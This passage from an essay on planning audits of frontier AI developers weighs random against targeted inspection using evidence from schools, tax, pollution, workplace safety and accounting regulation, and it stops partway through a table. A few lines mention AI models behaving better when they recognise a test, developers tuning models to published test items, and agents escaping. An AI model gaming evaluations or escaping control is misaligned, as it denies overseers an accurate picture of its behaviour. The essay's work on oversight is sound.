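In 2012, the Department for Education exempted primary and secondary schools rated outstanding, the highest of four grades, from routine inspection by Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate. It wanted to reduce the burden on successful schools. Ofsted could still visit if a school changed significantly or if a risk assessment, based on complaints and on performance and staffing data, raised concerns. In effect, inspections of these schools were all targeted, and none were assigned at random.

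By the time the government lifted the exemption in November 2020, 43% of the 3,400 exempt outstanding schools had gone at least ten years without a graded inspection. Ofsted's *A return to inspection* (2022) reports the results for the first 371 to receive one, in 2021/22. On average, their last inspection had been more than 13 years earlier. 17% remained outstanding, 62% dropped to good, and 21% fell below good. Ofsted had assessed the risk at these schools many times without finding enough concern in their data to prompt an inspection.

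Some of the downgrades probably had other causes. Ofsted first inspected the schools that had waited longest, and its 2019 framework had made the top grade harder to earn. Ofsted's *Main findings* (2024) shows that the share of all outstanding schools keeping the grade at a graded inspection later rose, from 16% in 2021/22 to 21% and then 39%. Whittaker, in *More 'outstanding' schools keep top Ofsted grade, but why?*, reports several explanations. Schools may have learned what the new framework rewarded, and those inspected later had gone less time without inspection. Inspectors may also have become reluctant to downgrade schools after a coroner ruled that an inspection had contributed to the death of a headteacher, Ruth Perry. Ofsted said there was no clear reason for the rise.

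During the exemption, Ofsted inspected outstanding schools because of a concern or a significant change, and the school lost that grade in 71% of those inspections. Between 2021 and 2024, 70% of previously exempt schools lost it at a graded inspection, even though Ofsted was no longer choosing them because of concerns. The tougher framework must account for part of the second figure, so the risk assessment may have been better than this comparison makes it look. But the risk assessment clearly left many schools with a grade they no longer deserved.

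National statistics showed little sign of a problem until inspectors returned. The share of all schools rated outstanding went from 20% in 2012 to 19% in 2021, then fell to 14% by August 2024. Ofsted points out that when strong schools are inspected less often, their ratings have fewer chances to fall. Likewise, units that rank low in a frontier developer's audit plan would have fewer chances to have problems recorded.

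Most of the downgraded schools were still rated good, and inspectors found safeguarding ineffective at only 3% of the first 371. The exemption seems to have hidden a lot of ordinary decline and a smaller number of serious failures. At an AI developer, a unit that an auditor skips for three years would go through about ten major releases, though nobody proposes leaving one unexamined for 13 years.

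### Tax audits that also measure the problem

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long run both random and targeted audits. Its research programme randomly selects about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, while its operational audits target returns that look wrong. The random audits also supply the data for one of the formulas the IRS uses to choose returns for operational audits.

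Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, asked whether one set of audits could do both jobs. They treated the IRS's random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results were already known, as the whole population. In each simulated year, a selection method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. Results arrived a year late, as they often do in practice, so all methods chose at random for the first two years. They repeated the simulation 20 times with different subsets of returns.

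Greedy selection, the simplest method, always picks the returns with the highest predicted underpayment. A second method picks 90% of returns this way and the other 10% at random. The researchers designed a third method, which groups returns by predicted risk, picks a group with a probability that rises with its risk, and then picks a return at random within the group. Because every return has a known chance of selection under this method, the researchers could correct for the uneven sampling by giving more weight to results from returns that were unlikely to be chosen.

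| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error in the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits that changed almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Risk-weighted sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Fully random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Greedy selection found the most money, but its estimate of underpayment across all taxpayers was off by 16.4% on average. Making 10% of the choices at random cut that error by more than half and reduced the money found by about 5%, a difference within the margin of error.

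Risk-weighted sampling almost eliminated the average error, but estimates from individual runs had a spread of 31%. Even with 600 audits a year, a single run's estimate could easily be a third too high or too low. An auditor with a few dozen random tests at one AI developer should expect much rougher estimates. At that scale, random tests are better for discovering that a neglected area has a problem than for measuring how large the problem is.

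Random selection sacrificed little in tax audits, but that may not hold for AI either. Tax returns vary so much that even greedy selection picked many returns that a random draw might have picked. Henderson and colleagues warn that this accidental exploration may not be enough in a larger population. An auditor who keeps returning to the same access-control systems explores much less by accident.

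### Waiting for complaints in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws on auditing AI that regulators have enforced for several years. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates or decide promotions must have the tool independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, largely by responding to complaints.

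The New York State Comptroller reviewed that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that an operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. DCWP received very few complaints during the period, but it had not checked whether the hotline was passing them on.

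Job applicants would probably have rarely complained even with a perfect hotline, because they may not know that an employer used a tool to reject them, let alone whether the tool's bias audit met the law's requirements. *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (National Law Review, 2026) concludes that structured reviews are often the only way to detect violations.

DCWP reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public notices. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Choosing companies without waiting for a complaint did little good, because DCWP's reviewers missed most of the potential problems.

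The 32 companies were also a poor sample because researchers had listed only companies that had published audits, so those that ignored the law altogether could not be selected. An auditor of a frontier developer could make the same mistake by drawing random tests from the developer's own list of controls instead of from the paths to harm traced during planning.

In its reply, DCWP said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. It fully accepted ten of the 13 recommendations but declined to look for violations beyond complaints or to study why complaints were so rare. Its position is partly circular, because an agency that relies on a failing complaint system will see little evidence of violations however many there are. The resource limits were real, but properly checking even a dozen randomly chosen employers a year would have tested the claim that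 non-compliance was not widespread.

DCWP now has more capacity for such checks. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that a new commissioner has set up a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, and that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450.

### How many random tests are enough

If a control fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* random tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 10%, ten tests have a 65% chance of finding a failure, and 22 tests have about a 90% chance.

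| Random tests | True failure rate of 5% | True failure rate of 10% | True failure rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 89% |
| 22 | 68% | 90% | 99% |
| 45 | 90% | 99% | Over 99% |

These figures hold only if the tests are independent and each one catches any failure present. If the auditor misses half the failures, a true rate of 10% looks like 5%, and the chance of finding anything in 22 tests drops from 90% to 68%. Tests also provide less information when their failures share a cause. If the 22 tests overlapped as much as the access-control tests did in the earlier correction for correlation, they would be equivalent to about seven independent tests and have roughly a 50% chance of finding a failure.

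The record of the purged incident logs includes an assumption that four tests take six auditor-days, or a day and a half each. At that pace, 60 auditor-days are enough for 40 tests, or eight in each of the five units. If one unit has a true failure rate of 10%, eight tests have a 57% chance of finding at least one failure there.

The auditor could instead draw two of the five units by lottery and run 20 tests in each. If the bad unit is drawn, the tests have an 88% chance of exposing it, but it is drawn only 40% of the time, so the overall chance is 35%. Spreading the tests is better for detecting a problem, but concentrating them gives a better estimate of the failure rate in the chosen units and saves time if the auditor needs several days to learn how each unit works.

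Setting the random share as a number of tests makes more sense than setting it as a percentage. In the tax study, 10% meant 60 audits a year, but 10% of 300 auditor-days is 30 days, enough for only 20 tests, or four per unit. If the failure rate is 10%, four tests would find no failures about two times in three. So for a small audit, a random share of 20% is closer to a minimum than to a generous allowance.

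### Giving severe failures a better chance of selection

If an auditor selects controls purely at random, one that protects model weights is as likely to be tested as one that governs the format of a report. Suppose a developer has 200 controls, including 40 critical ones whose individual failure could allow catastrophic harm. If the auditor tests 40 of the 200, each control has a one in five chance of selection. If four of the critical controls are faulty, the auditor has a 59% chance of testing at least one of the faulty ones.

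Stratifying means dividing the controls into groups and drawing a set number from each. If the auditor draws 20 tests from the 40 critical controls and 20 from the other 160, the chance of testing at least one of the four faulty critical controls rises to 95%, but each non-critical control's chance of selection falls from one in five to one in eight. For frontier AI, the gain seems to outweigh the loss. The groups should reflect the harm a failure could do, because grouping controls by past deficiencies would let the old record influence the random selection again.

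To estimate an overall failure rate from this sample, the auditor must correct for the uneven selection, as Henderson and colleagues did. Each critical control tested represents two controls, and each of the others tested represents eight. One critical failure and three others represent 2 + 24 = 26 failures among 200 controls, or 13%, whereas the raw rate is four in 40, or 10%. The estimate is fragile, because one fewer failure among the less critical controls would lower it to 9%.

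### The cost of checking what looks sound

Random tests turn up fewer failures than targeted ones. In the running example, access control had an estimated failure rate of 35%, so 40 more tests there would find about 14 failures, while 40 tests in areas with a 10% failure rate would find about four. By choosing the second set, the auditor would find about ten fewer failures, and the developer's staff would spend time proving that sound controls work. In the tax study, more than half of the fully random audits changed the tax owed by less than $200, and Henderson and colleagues note that such audits can seem unfair to people who did nothing wrong.

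For an AI audit, the comparison overstates the loss. Many of the 14 access-control failures would have a cause the auditor already knows, while four failures in a supposedly sound area could change the plan. Passes would also be useful. Eight passes in a previously untested unit would lower its estimated failure rate from 20% to 2/18, or 11%, giving the auditor some justification for spending fewer targeted days there.

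The burden argument is stronger for schools and taxpayers than for frontier developers. A small school has few staff to spare for an inspection, and a compliant taxpayer gains nothing from an audit. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue can afford 60 days of random checks, and a mistaken belief that its controls are sound could harm many people outside the company.

### Examining every unit

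The auditor should examine every AI developer and use random selection only to choose which controls and occasions to test at each one. An inspectorate with thousands of schools or taxpayers can learn about the whole group from a random sample that leaves most of them out. With six AI companies, results from five would be weak evidence about the sixth.

The same reasoning applies to units within a developer. They do different work, so a sound incident-response team is little evidence of sound capability testing. Some units also have too few events in a year for sampling to be useful. If a developer makes three major release decisions a year, the auditor should examine all three.

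Full coverage is feasible even on a much larger scale, given enough money and time. England has nearly 22,000 state-funded schools, and Ofsted's *Main findings* (2025) reports that every school open in April 2021 had been inspected by August 2025. The government had provided extra funding for inspections missed during the pandemic.

The number of tests per unit is the harder constraint. At a developer with twelve units, five random tests in each would take 90 of the 300 auditor-days and give a 41% chance of finding at least one failure in a unit with a 10% failure rate. Ten tests in each would take 180 days and raise the chance to 65%. Twenty-two in each would take 396 days, more than the whole audit. Five tests per unit seems a reasonable minimum for a twelve-unit developer, with extra tests for units where a failure could be catastrophic. The auditor should report the small number of tests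 with any clean result, because five passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

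## How developers respond to being targeted

Random tests keep an auditor from relying on a lopsided record, but the developer can still read the plan. If managers learn that access control will get 71 auditor-days and release decisions 33, they can move their best engineers to access control before the auditor arrives. The developer might fix access control permanently, which is the purpose of targeting. It might also neglect release decisions to free up those engineers, or stop recording problems that would attract the auditor. In each case, the plan would change next year's record, whether or not the developer had become safer.

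### Escalating scrutiny

Economists usually start from a model that Winston Harrington published in 1988. It sought to explain why American factories seemed to obey environmental rules more often than rare inspections and small fines gave them reason to. In the model, as Stafford (2008) describes it in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, the regulator sorts factories into two groups by their record and inspects the target group more often. A factory caught in violation goes into the target group and can leave only after passing an inspection there. Being caught therefore brings extra inspections as well as a fine, which gives factories more reason to comply.

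Added scrutiny after a detected violation can greatly increase what a developer stands to lose. If an auditor has a 10% chance of detecting a skipped risk assessment and the fine is $1 million, the expected cost of skipping it is 0.1 × $1 million, or $100,000. If detection also brings scrutiny that costs the developer $5 million in staff time and delays, the expected cost is 0.1 × ($1 million + $5 million), or $600,000. A developer that saves $300,000 by skipping the assessment would skip it in the first case but not in the second.

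The full two-group model gives a less reassuring result. Suppose a rule costs a developer $0.6 million a year to follow. In the ordinary group, inspectors visit in 10% of years and impose no fine. In the target group, they visit in 50% of years, the fine is $1 million, and a developer that passes an inspection has a 50% chance of returning to the ordinary group. The developer values a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

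In the target group, violating the rule costs a developer an expected $0.5 million a year, which is less than the cost of complying. But complying also gives the developer a 25% chance each year of returning to the ordinary group. That chance is worth about $325,000, which lowers the net cost of complying to about $275,000, so the developer complies. Once back in the ordinary group, it violates the rule again, because the risk of another spell in the target group costs it only about $130,000 a year.

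Over time, the developer spends 29% of its years in the target group and complies only in those years. Inspectors visit in 21% of years on average. If they had visited at that rate regardless of the developer's record, the expected fine would have been $0.21 million and the developer would never have complied. Escalation has raised compliance from zero to 29% without more inspections, but the developer still breaks the rule in 71% of years. That rate may be acceptable for minor pollution, but it would be far too high for a control that protects model weights, so critical controls need a serious consequence for the first violation.

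Several of the model's assumptions also fit frontier developers poorly.

| Assumption | Does it hold for frontier developers? |
|---|---|
| The regulator decides who gets more inspections | Seldom; in Illinois the developer hires the auditor and could replace one who escalates |
| Some firms get only light inspection | Not if every developer has an annual audit, but it can hold for units within a developer |
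| An inspection detects any current violation | No; auditors test samples, and an AI model may behave better when it recognises a test |
| Extra scrutiny is costly to the firm | Doubtful; $5 million is little to a company with billions in revenue, unless scrutiny delays a release |
| The firm cares about later years | Less so if it expects the next year or two to decide the race |

If the developer in the example valued a dollar next year at only 40 cents today, it would violate the rule in both groups. Stafford also notes that the best fine for the ordinary group depends on how compliance costs vary between firms, so letting first offenders off is not always the right policy, even in theory.

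People respond to escalation less sharply than the model predicts. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports a laboratory test that moved participants between two groups with different inspection rates and fines. Compliance changed less sharply than predicted, and the researchers could explain the difference by assuming that people reason imperfectly. An auditor should expect escalation to improve a developer's compliance, but not abruptly.

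A regulator may not need to catch a violation before it places a firm under closer scrutiny. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that inspection costs fall if the regulator moves firms into the target group at random and releases them only after a clean inspection. In the example, a random 10% draw each year would give the developer the same incentives and eliminate the ordinary group's inspections, which make up a third of the total. An AI auditor couldn't drop all of those inspections, because nobody would then see what was happening in the ordinary group. But the auditor could use part of the random share to draw one unit a year for a deep examination that ends only when the unit passes.

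*Regulatory Dealing* suggests an explanation other than Harrington's for the factories' good behaviour, which is that the agency tolerates violations in some places to get more compliance in others. An AI auditor might be tempted to make the same trade with a client, overlooking a late risk assessment in return for quick repairs to access control. This might improve safety that year, but the auditor would leave a deficiency out of the register, so the next auditor would plan from a false record.

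### Evidence from air pollution

The best estimate of escalation's effects comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency, which labels repeat and serious offenders "high priority violators". In a working paper, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2018) describe a Texas oil refinery that received the label in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. Its fine for a minor release in 2012 was double what it would otherwise have been. The refinery made two investments in pollution control and lost the label in 2013.

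*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) uses seven years of records on nearly all plants in heavily polluting industries. It estimates what fines, inspections, the label and new equipment cost the plants, then simulates other schedules of fines. The published version estimates that pollution damage would have been 164% higher if the EPA had collected the same total in fines without escalating them. Without escalation, the EPA would have had to raise fines by 519% to hold pollution at its actual level.

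Much of that benefit depends on plants' compliance costs differing in ways the regulator can't see. In the working paper's model, ending escalation raised the share of high priority violators from 1.4% to 4.8% if all plants had the same costs, and from 1.3% to 30.1% if costs could differ. With flat fines, the plants that find compliance most expensive stay in violation, while escalating fines give them a stronger reason to comply. Steeper escalation would have added little, since doubling the fines for high priority violators cut pollution damage by less than 3%.

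For an audit planner, the study's main limitation is that its simulations varied fines but not inspections, because its method could not vary inspection policy. By its estimates, an inspection costs a plant about as much as an $8,200 fine, though that figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The label itself costs as much as a $10,900 fine every quarter, perhaps by hurting the plant's reputation. So the study is good evidence for escalating penalties but weaker evidence for escalating auditor-days. An AI auditor who can only add days might get a stronger response by publishing which developers are on a higher step of the ladder.

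Nobody has yet separated these effects for audits. *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026) proposes to estimate how much audit firms respond to the current inspection and how much to the prospect of stricter ones later, but it has no results so far.

### Announcing the focus areas or keeping them secret

Whether an auditor should announce which controls it will test depends on how large the penalty is for a detected failure. Suppose the auditor can test two of ten controls. If it keeps the choice secret, the developer faces a 20% chance of a test on each. If it announces the two, the developer knows it will be penalized in full for neglecting either of them and not at all for neglecting the other eight.

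| Cost of maintaining a control | Cost of a detected failure | Controls maintained if the choice is secret | Controls maintained if announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3 million | $1 million | 0 | 2 |
| $0.3 million | $2 million | 10 | 2 |
| $0.1 million | $1 million | 10 | 2 |

In the first row, a secret test has an expected cost of only $0.2 million, so the developer neglects all ten controls. If the choice of controls is announced, it maintains two. In the other rows, the threat of a secret test is strong enough that the developer maintains all ten, and announcing the choice leads it to neglect eight.

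Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, argued that incentives need to be concentrated on those who find the required behaviour hard. He developed the argument with police and speeding drivers, then applied it to school exams, where it means telling pupils who struggle to learn exactly what the exam will cover. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005), in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns*, showed that occasional bursts of intense policing can be part of the best strategy. Eeckhout was surprised to learn that Belgian police announced their speed checks in advance, according to the Barcelona School of Economics, but the police knew from trial runs that the announcements reduced speeding.

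Evidence from accounting shows that auditors improve where they expect inspectors to look. When PCAOB inspectors reported more deficiencies in audits of companies' internal controls, audit firms began to issue more adverse opinions on those controls. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* found that adverse opinions became more common for companies whose accounts were misstated, so the firms were not just being cautious.

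Targeting draws effort away from the areas that inspectors are less likely to visit. In an experiment described in *The Impact of Account-Level Inspection Risk on Audit Program Planning Decisions* (2024), 182 experienced auditors planned more hours for an account that inspectors were likely to examine and took hours from other accounts, even those with a high risk of misstatement. *The Effect of Anticipated Inspection Focus on Audit Effort*, a conference paper, found that auditors worked harder on an area of ordinary risk if they expected inspectors to focus on it, which narrowed the gap between their effort there and on high-risk accounts.

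Inspection pressure can harm judgement as well as shift where people spend their time. In *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?*, Bhaskar had participants act as auditors of two clients over 20 rounds, with the riskier client more likely to face inspection. Inspections increased effort only for the riskier client, and participants made worse decisions about the other client than with no inspections. Bhaskar attributes this to anxiety about the inspected client. A follow-up with looser limits on resources suggested that the harm arises mainly when resources are tight.

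Field data are consistent with this. *Costs and Benefits of a Risk-Based PCAOB Inspection Regime* (Christensen, Newton and Wilkins, 2024) found that auditors put more effort into clients with a high risk of inspection, and those clients were less likely to restate their accounts later. When staff were most stretched, auditors paid less attention to other clients. According to the University of Kansas, where Wilkins works, the study found more benefits than costs overall.

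Frontier developers have plenty of money, but probably few people who understand both their models and their controls, so targeting one area could draw effort away from others. If an auditor announces a focus on agent monitoring, the people who improve it may be the ones who would otherwise have run the capability tests.

Improvement may also be temporary. Aobdia and Petacchi's *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* studies inspections that large audit firms carry out on their own staff. Audit teams could often predict which audits the firm would select, and they worked harder on those. They returned to their earlier level of effort after a good rating but worked harder in later years after a bad one. A developer's staff might similarly relax once their unit leaves the priority list, so the auditor shouldn't promise when the next visit will be.

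PCAOB staff have published their priorities every year since 2019, but the PCAOB also builds unpredictable procedures and selections into each plan. In 2020 board member Megan Zietsman said that firms had learned to anticipate the focus areas and were emphasizing them over equally important areas. The board therefore raised the share of random selections for 2021 and added areas that inspectors had examined less often, as Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB changes 2021 inspection focus areas as a result of COVID-19* (2020) reported. Random selection may not entirely solve the problem, and Bhaskar warns that it could make auditors more anxious because they would feel unable to manage the risk.

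How much an AI auditor should disclose in advance probably depends on whether it is auditing controls or testing models. If an auditor announces that developers must keep flagged sessions for 90 days, a developer preparing for the audit will start keeping them, as the auditor intended. But if the auditor publishes the exact hacking tasks for a capability test, the developer can adjust the model to those tasks without changing its ability on others. An auditor could therefore publish the requirements and broad priorities but withhold the test items, the dates, and which accounts and release decisions it will sample.

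A short public list of exact requirements may work best for developers with weak safety teams, for which compliance is expensive. For a developer that could meet most requirements cheaply, a secret sample should lead to broader compliance. In either case, detected failures must have consequences. If a developer would save far more by skipping a control than it would lose to any penalty, neither secrecy nor an announcement will secure all ten controls, and the remedy is to impose a larger consequence or test every critical control.

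OpenAI has in effect announced focus areas for its first embedded reviews, so its staff know where outsiders will look over the next few months. Any improvement in safeguards there may well be real, but an auditor should use the random share of its inspections to check whether areas outside the reviews, such as release decisions, have gotten worse.

### When reporting an incident brings the auditor

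Earlier in the plan, a serious incident triggered extra work. The developer is often the only party that knows about the incident, so this trigger penalises developers for reporting. If reporting an incident always costs the developer $5 million in extra scrutiny, while hiding it carries a 10% chance of both that cost and a $1 million fine, then hiding it has an expected cost of $0.6 million. A developer that considered only these costs would hide every incident it could.

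A regulator can change that calculation in three ways: by raising the penalty for concealment, reducing the cost of reporting, or making discovery more likely, for example by protecting whistleblowers. This table gives the penalty that would make reporting cheaper than concealment, assuming that a discovered incident still brings scrutiny costing $5 million.

| Chance that a hidden incident comes out | Penalty needed if reporting costs $5 million | Penalty needed if reporting costs $1 million |
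|---|---|---|
| 10% | $45 million | $5 million |
| 40% | $7.5 million | None |

Penalties must be very large to work on their own, because the developer expects to escape them nine times in ten. Illinois' maximum fines of $1 million and $3 million would be enough only in the last case, where reporting costs little and secrets tend to come out. Credit for reporting and protection for whistleblowers should therefore do more than a moderate increase in fines.

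The EPA has offered such credit since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds, reports and corrects its own violation can avoid the punitive part of the penalty. Stafford lists nine conditions, including that the company must report within 21 days and before an inspector announces a visit, normally correct the violation within 60 days, and prevent a recurrence. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify, and the company must still give up any money it saved by breaking the rule.

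The policy's results are mixed. About 1,500 facilities reported violations under it in 2005, while the EPA inspected or evaluated 21,000. Of the disclosures from 2001 to 2005 with data on penalties, 97% led to a complete waiver. But an analysis of the early years found that most disclosures concerned paperwork, so credit for disclosure can bring in many reports without revealing the important violations. Stafford's earlier research also found no significant evidence that the federal policy had improved compliance with hazardous-waste rules.

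Giving credit for self-reporting can also weaken compliance. Stafford added self-reporting to Harrington's model and distinguished accidental violations, such as an undetected leak, from deliberate ones. In the model, credit led more factories to look for leaks and repair them. In some cases it also gave factories more reason to avoid deliberate violations. In others, a factory could leave the target group by reporting a leak instead of passing an inspection, so it stopped controlling its pollution. Stafford found that this happened only within a small range of costs, but nobody knows how many factories fall within that range.

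An auditor can avoid that problem by reducing the penalty for developers that report their own failures while keeping the same standard for leaving the priority list. A developer that promptly reported an agent's escape might get a short review of the controls involved, capped at a fixed number of days, but it would still have to pass a test of the repaired control. If the auditor found an escape that managers had known about and hidden, the unit would move up the ladder and the review would extend to related controls. The EPA's exclusions for repeat violations and serious harm also seem worth copying.

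Recording less is harder to deter than reporting less, because a developer that never investigates has nothing to conceal. Cooley explains that the Illinois Act's 72-hour deadline begins when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that a critical incident has occurred. A company that reads fewer agent logs will reach that point less often. Lana Friesen has also modelled the case in which a firm's own audit makes a violation easier for inspectors to find. In that case, the firm can avoid some risk by not looking for problems.

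The remedy is to audit how a developer searches for incidents as well as what it finds. An auditor could set a minimum share of agent logs for the developer to review, and record missing logs or an abandoned investigation as deficiencies in their own right. OpenAI lengthened its own list of failures by searching old records for missed incidents. If audit planners punished it for the longer list, OpenAI and its competitors would learn not to search their records.

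Whistleblowers can reveal what managers have chosen not to report. Cooley notes that Illinois, like California, protects them and requires internal channels for safety concerns. An outside auditor could add a confidential reporting line and compare what employees describe with the developer's incident register. Employee reports work best for decisions that several people witnessed, such as a manager overruling a release review. They reveal little about an agent's action recorded only in a log that no one has read, so they can't replace the checks on logging.

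### Audit reports in court

Developers have another reason to limit what they record. Cooley, which advises technology companies, warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing unresolved risks and gaps between a company's policies and its practice. The findings could also serve as evidence in investigations, enforcement and private lawsuits. California's complaint against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own count of its incidents, which gives developers grounds to take this risk seriously.

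Cooley suggests that companies review the role of legal privilege, which can protect communications with lawyers from disclosure. If developers respond by sending safety findings through their lawyers, auditors could lose the evidence they most need. Anthropic already withholds privileged material even from METR. An audit contract should require the developer to give the auditor the underlying facts, such as logs, test results and repair dates, even when its lawyers' advice about them stays private.

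American accounting offers a much more confidential model. The PCAOB keeps draft findings secret and never publishes quality-control criticisms that a firm fixes in time, which gives firms a strong reason to fix them. CLS Blue Sky Blog points out that firms may still share the findings with their clients' audit committees, and suggests that committees ask which draft findings are missing from the final report, and why. The board committees planned under the White House Accord could ask AI developers the same questions.

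In Illinois, a developer cannot keep its audit findings completely secret, because it must send the audit report to the attorney general, who enforces the Act. Sharing the report also lets other auditors look for the same weaknesses at other developers, and lets a later auditor check whether a repair lasted. Cooley says that audits can reduce the risk of regulatory inquiries and catch weaknesses before they lead to litigation. A developer that can show it found a fault and fixed it within a month should be in a better position in court than one that never looked.

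Limiting how regulators may use the reports would do more to keep developers candid than limiting who may read them. For instance, a state could promise not to seek a fine for a deficiency that the developer reported itself and fixed by the agreed date, unless the deficiency was a repeat, caused serious harm or involved concealment. The attorney general would still receive the full report, and an injured person could still sue. Lawmakers would probably have to write this promise into law, since a developer has little reason to trust an informal assurance from the office that can sue it.

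## Testing whether targeting works

An auditor can judge a targeted plan by how many deficiencies it finds or by how much harm it prevents, but a plan that finds many deficiencies may prevent little harm. Suppose a team examines one unit and finds ten deficiencies, nine of which the developer already knew about and was repairing. In the same time, the team could have examined another unit and found three unknown deficiencies, all of which the developer would then have fixed. The first choice produces more than three times as many findings but two fewer extra repairs.

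Auditors can easily count findings, but measuring what an audit prevented requires estimating what would have happened without it. The most reliable way to do that is to choose at random who gets audited.

### More findings, little less pollution

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an environmental regulator in India that roughly doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator had to assign the extra inspections at random within that group. Inspectors found many more factories above the legal pollution limit in this group than in the comparison group, but pollution fell only slightly. Most of the factories that responded had been just over the limit and moved to just under it.

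The factories had equipment that reduced pollution when they ran it. *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, published by Microeconomic Insights, explains that the regulator punished only the worst polluters, sometimes by shutting them down. An average factory would have escaped a penalty even if it had been inspected every day. The extra inspections found no additional factories polluting at five or ten times the limit, because the regulator already knew about those and visited them often.

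When the regulator chose which factories to inspect, it targeted heavily. Half the factories got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to pollute most might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimated that an inspection the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. They got that figure from a model fitted to the experiment, because no group of factories received extra inspections chosen by the regulator. The estimate is still the best evidence here that targeting can prevent more harm than random selection.

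I would hesitate to carry the factor of three over to AI, though.

The Indian regulator could close a factory and had years of experience with the worst ones, whereas an auditor new to a frontier developer lacks that power and has little comparable knowledge. The random share of an audit plan is meant to measure what the rest of the plan misses, but the experiment also suggests that it may prevent little harm directly, especially if ordinary deficiencies carry no consequence.

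### Choosing which workplaces to inspect

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee each year. Under one programme, which ran from 1999 to 2014, OSHA drew up yearly lists of workplaces with high injury rates, using figures about two years old. Local offices often had too few inspectors to visit every workplace on their list, so software randomly selected which ones they would visit. This random selection allowed researchers to treat the programme as an experiment.

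Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared the workplaces picked in the lottery with those that were not. Their sample contained 16,141 listings from the 2001 to 2010 lists in 29 states, and 6,977 of these listings were assigned to inspection. On average, each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes their estimate that each inspection had a social benefit of about $125,000, some 35 times its cost to OSHA.

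They then asked how many injuries OSHA could have prevented with the same number of inspections but a different rule for choosing workplaces.

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with OSHA's actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times |
| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 times |

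The simple four-year rule achieved three quarters of the improvement that the most sophisticated rule did (0.9 of 1.2). A single bad year may be bad luck, as with the hospital infections discussed earlier, and a longer record averages out some of that luck.

*Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) stresses that inspections don't necessarily do the most good at the workplaces with the worst records. In principle this matters a great deal, because an inspection prevents no injuries at a company that ignores it. But in the researchers' own results, ranking workplaces by predicted injuries did nearly as well as ranking them by predicted benefit. That is somewhat reassuring for AI auditors, who have no data from which to predict the benefit of an examination.

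The gains from the alternative rules are simulated, because OSHA never used those rules. Johnson and colleagues tested their models on workplaces left out of the training data, and got similar results when they trained on the earlier lists and tested on the later ones. The effect of inspections themselves is less certain. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports that the researchers' prespecified analysis found 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection over four years. This 4% reduction fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arnold Ventures calls the estimate conservative, because 24% of the workplaces not selected by the lottery were inspected within the next three years.

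The injury figures also came from employers. An inspection might lead an employer to record more of its injuries, which would hide some of the inspection's benefit, or to leave some out to avoid another visit, which would exaggerate the benefit. The researchers focused on injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, which are harder to leave out. Incident counts from AI developers have the same weakness, and they cover far fewer incidents.

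The four-year rule can't be copied directly either, because four years at a frontier developer would span about 13 major releases and much of the old evidence would be out of date. Combining one or two years of results from several developers is a more promising way to reduce the influence of luck.

### Risk scores that missed poor hospitals

A risk score can fail before anyone asks whether it helps prevent problems. In 2013, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health care in England, introduced a score for each hospital trust that combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, staff surveys and whistleblower reports. It planned to use these scores to decide which trusts to inspect. In *Intelligent Monitoring*, Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016) compared the scores with the ratings that large teams of inspectors later gave in 103 inspections of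 90 trusts.

| CQC's risk score | Rated good or outstanding | Rated as requiring improvement or inadequate | Share rated poorly |
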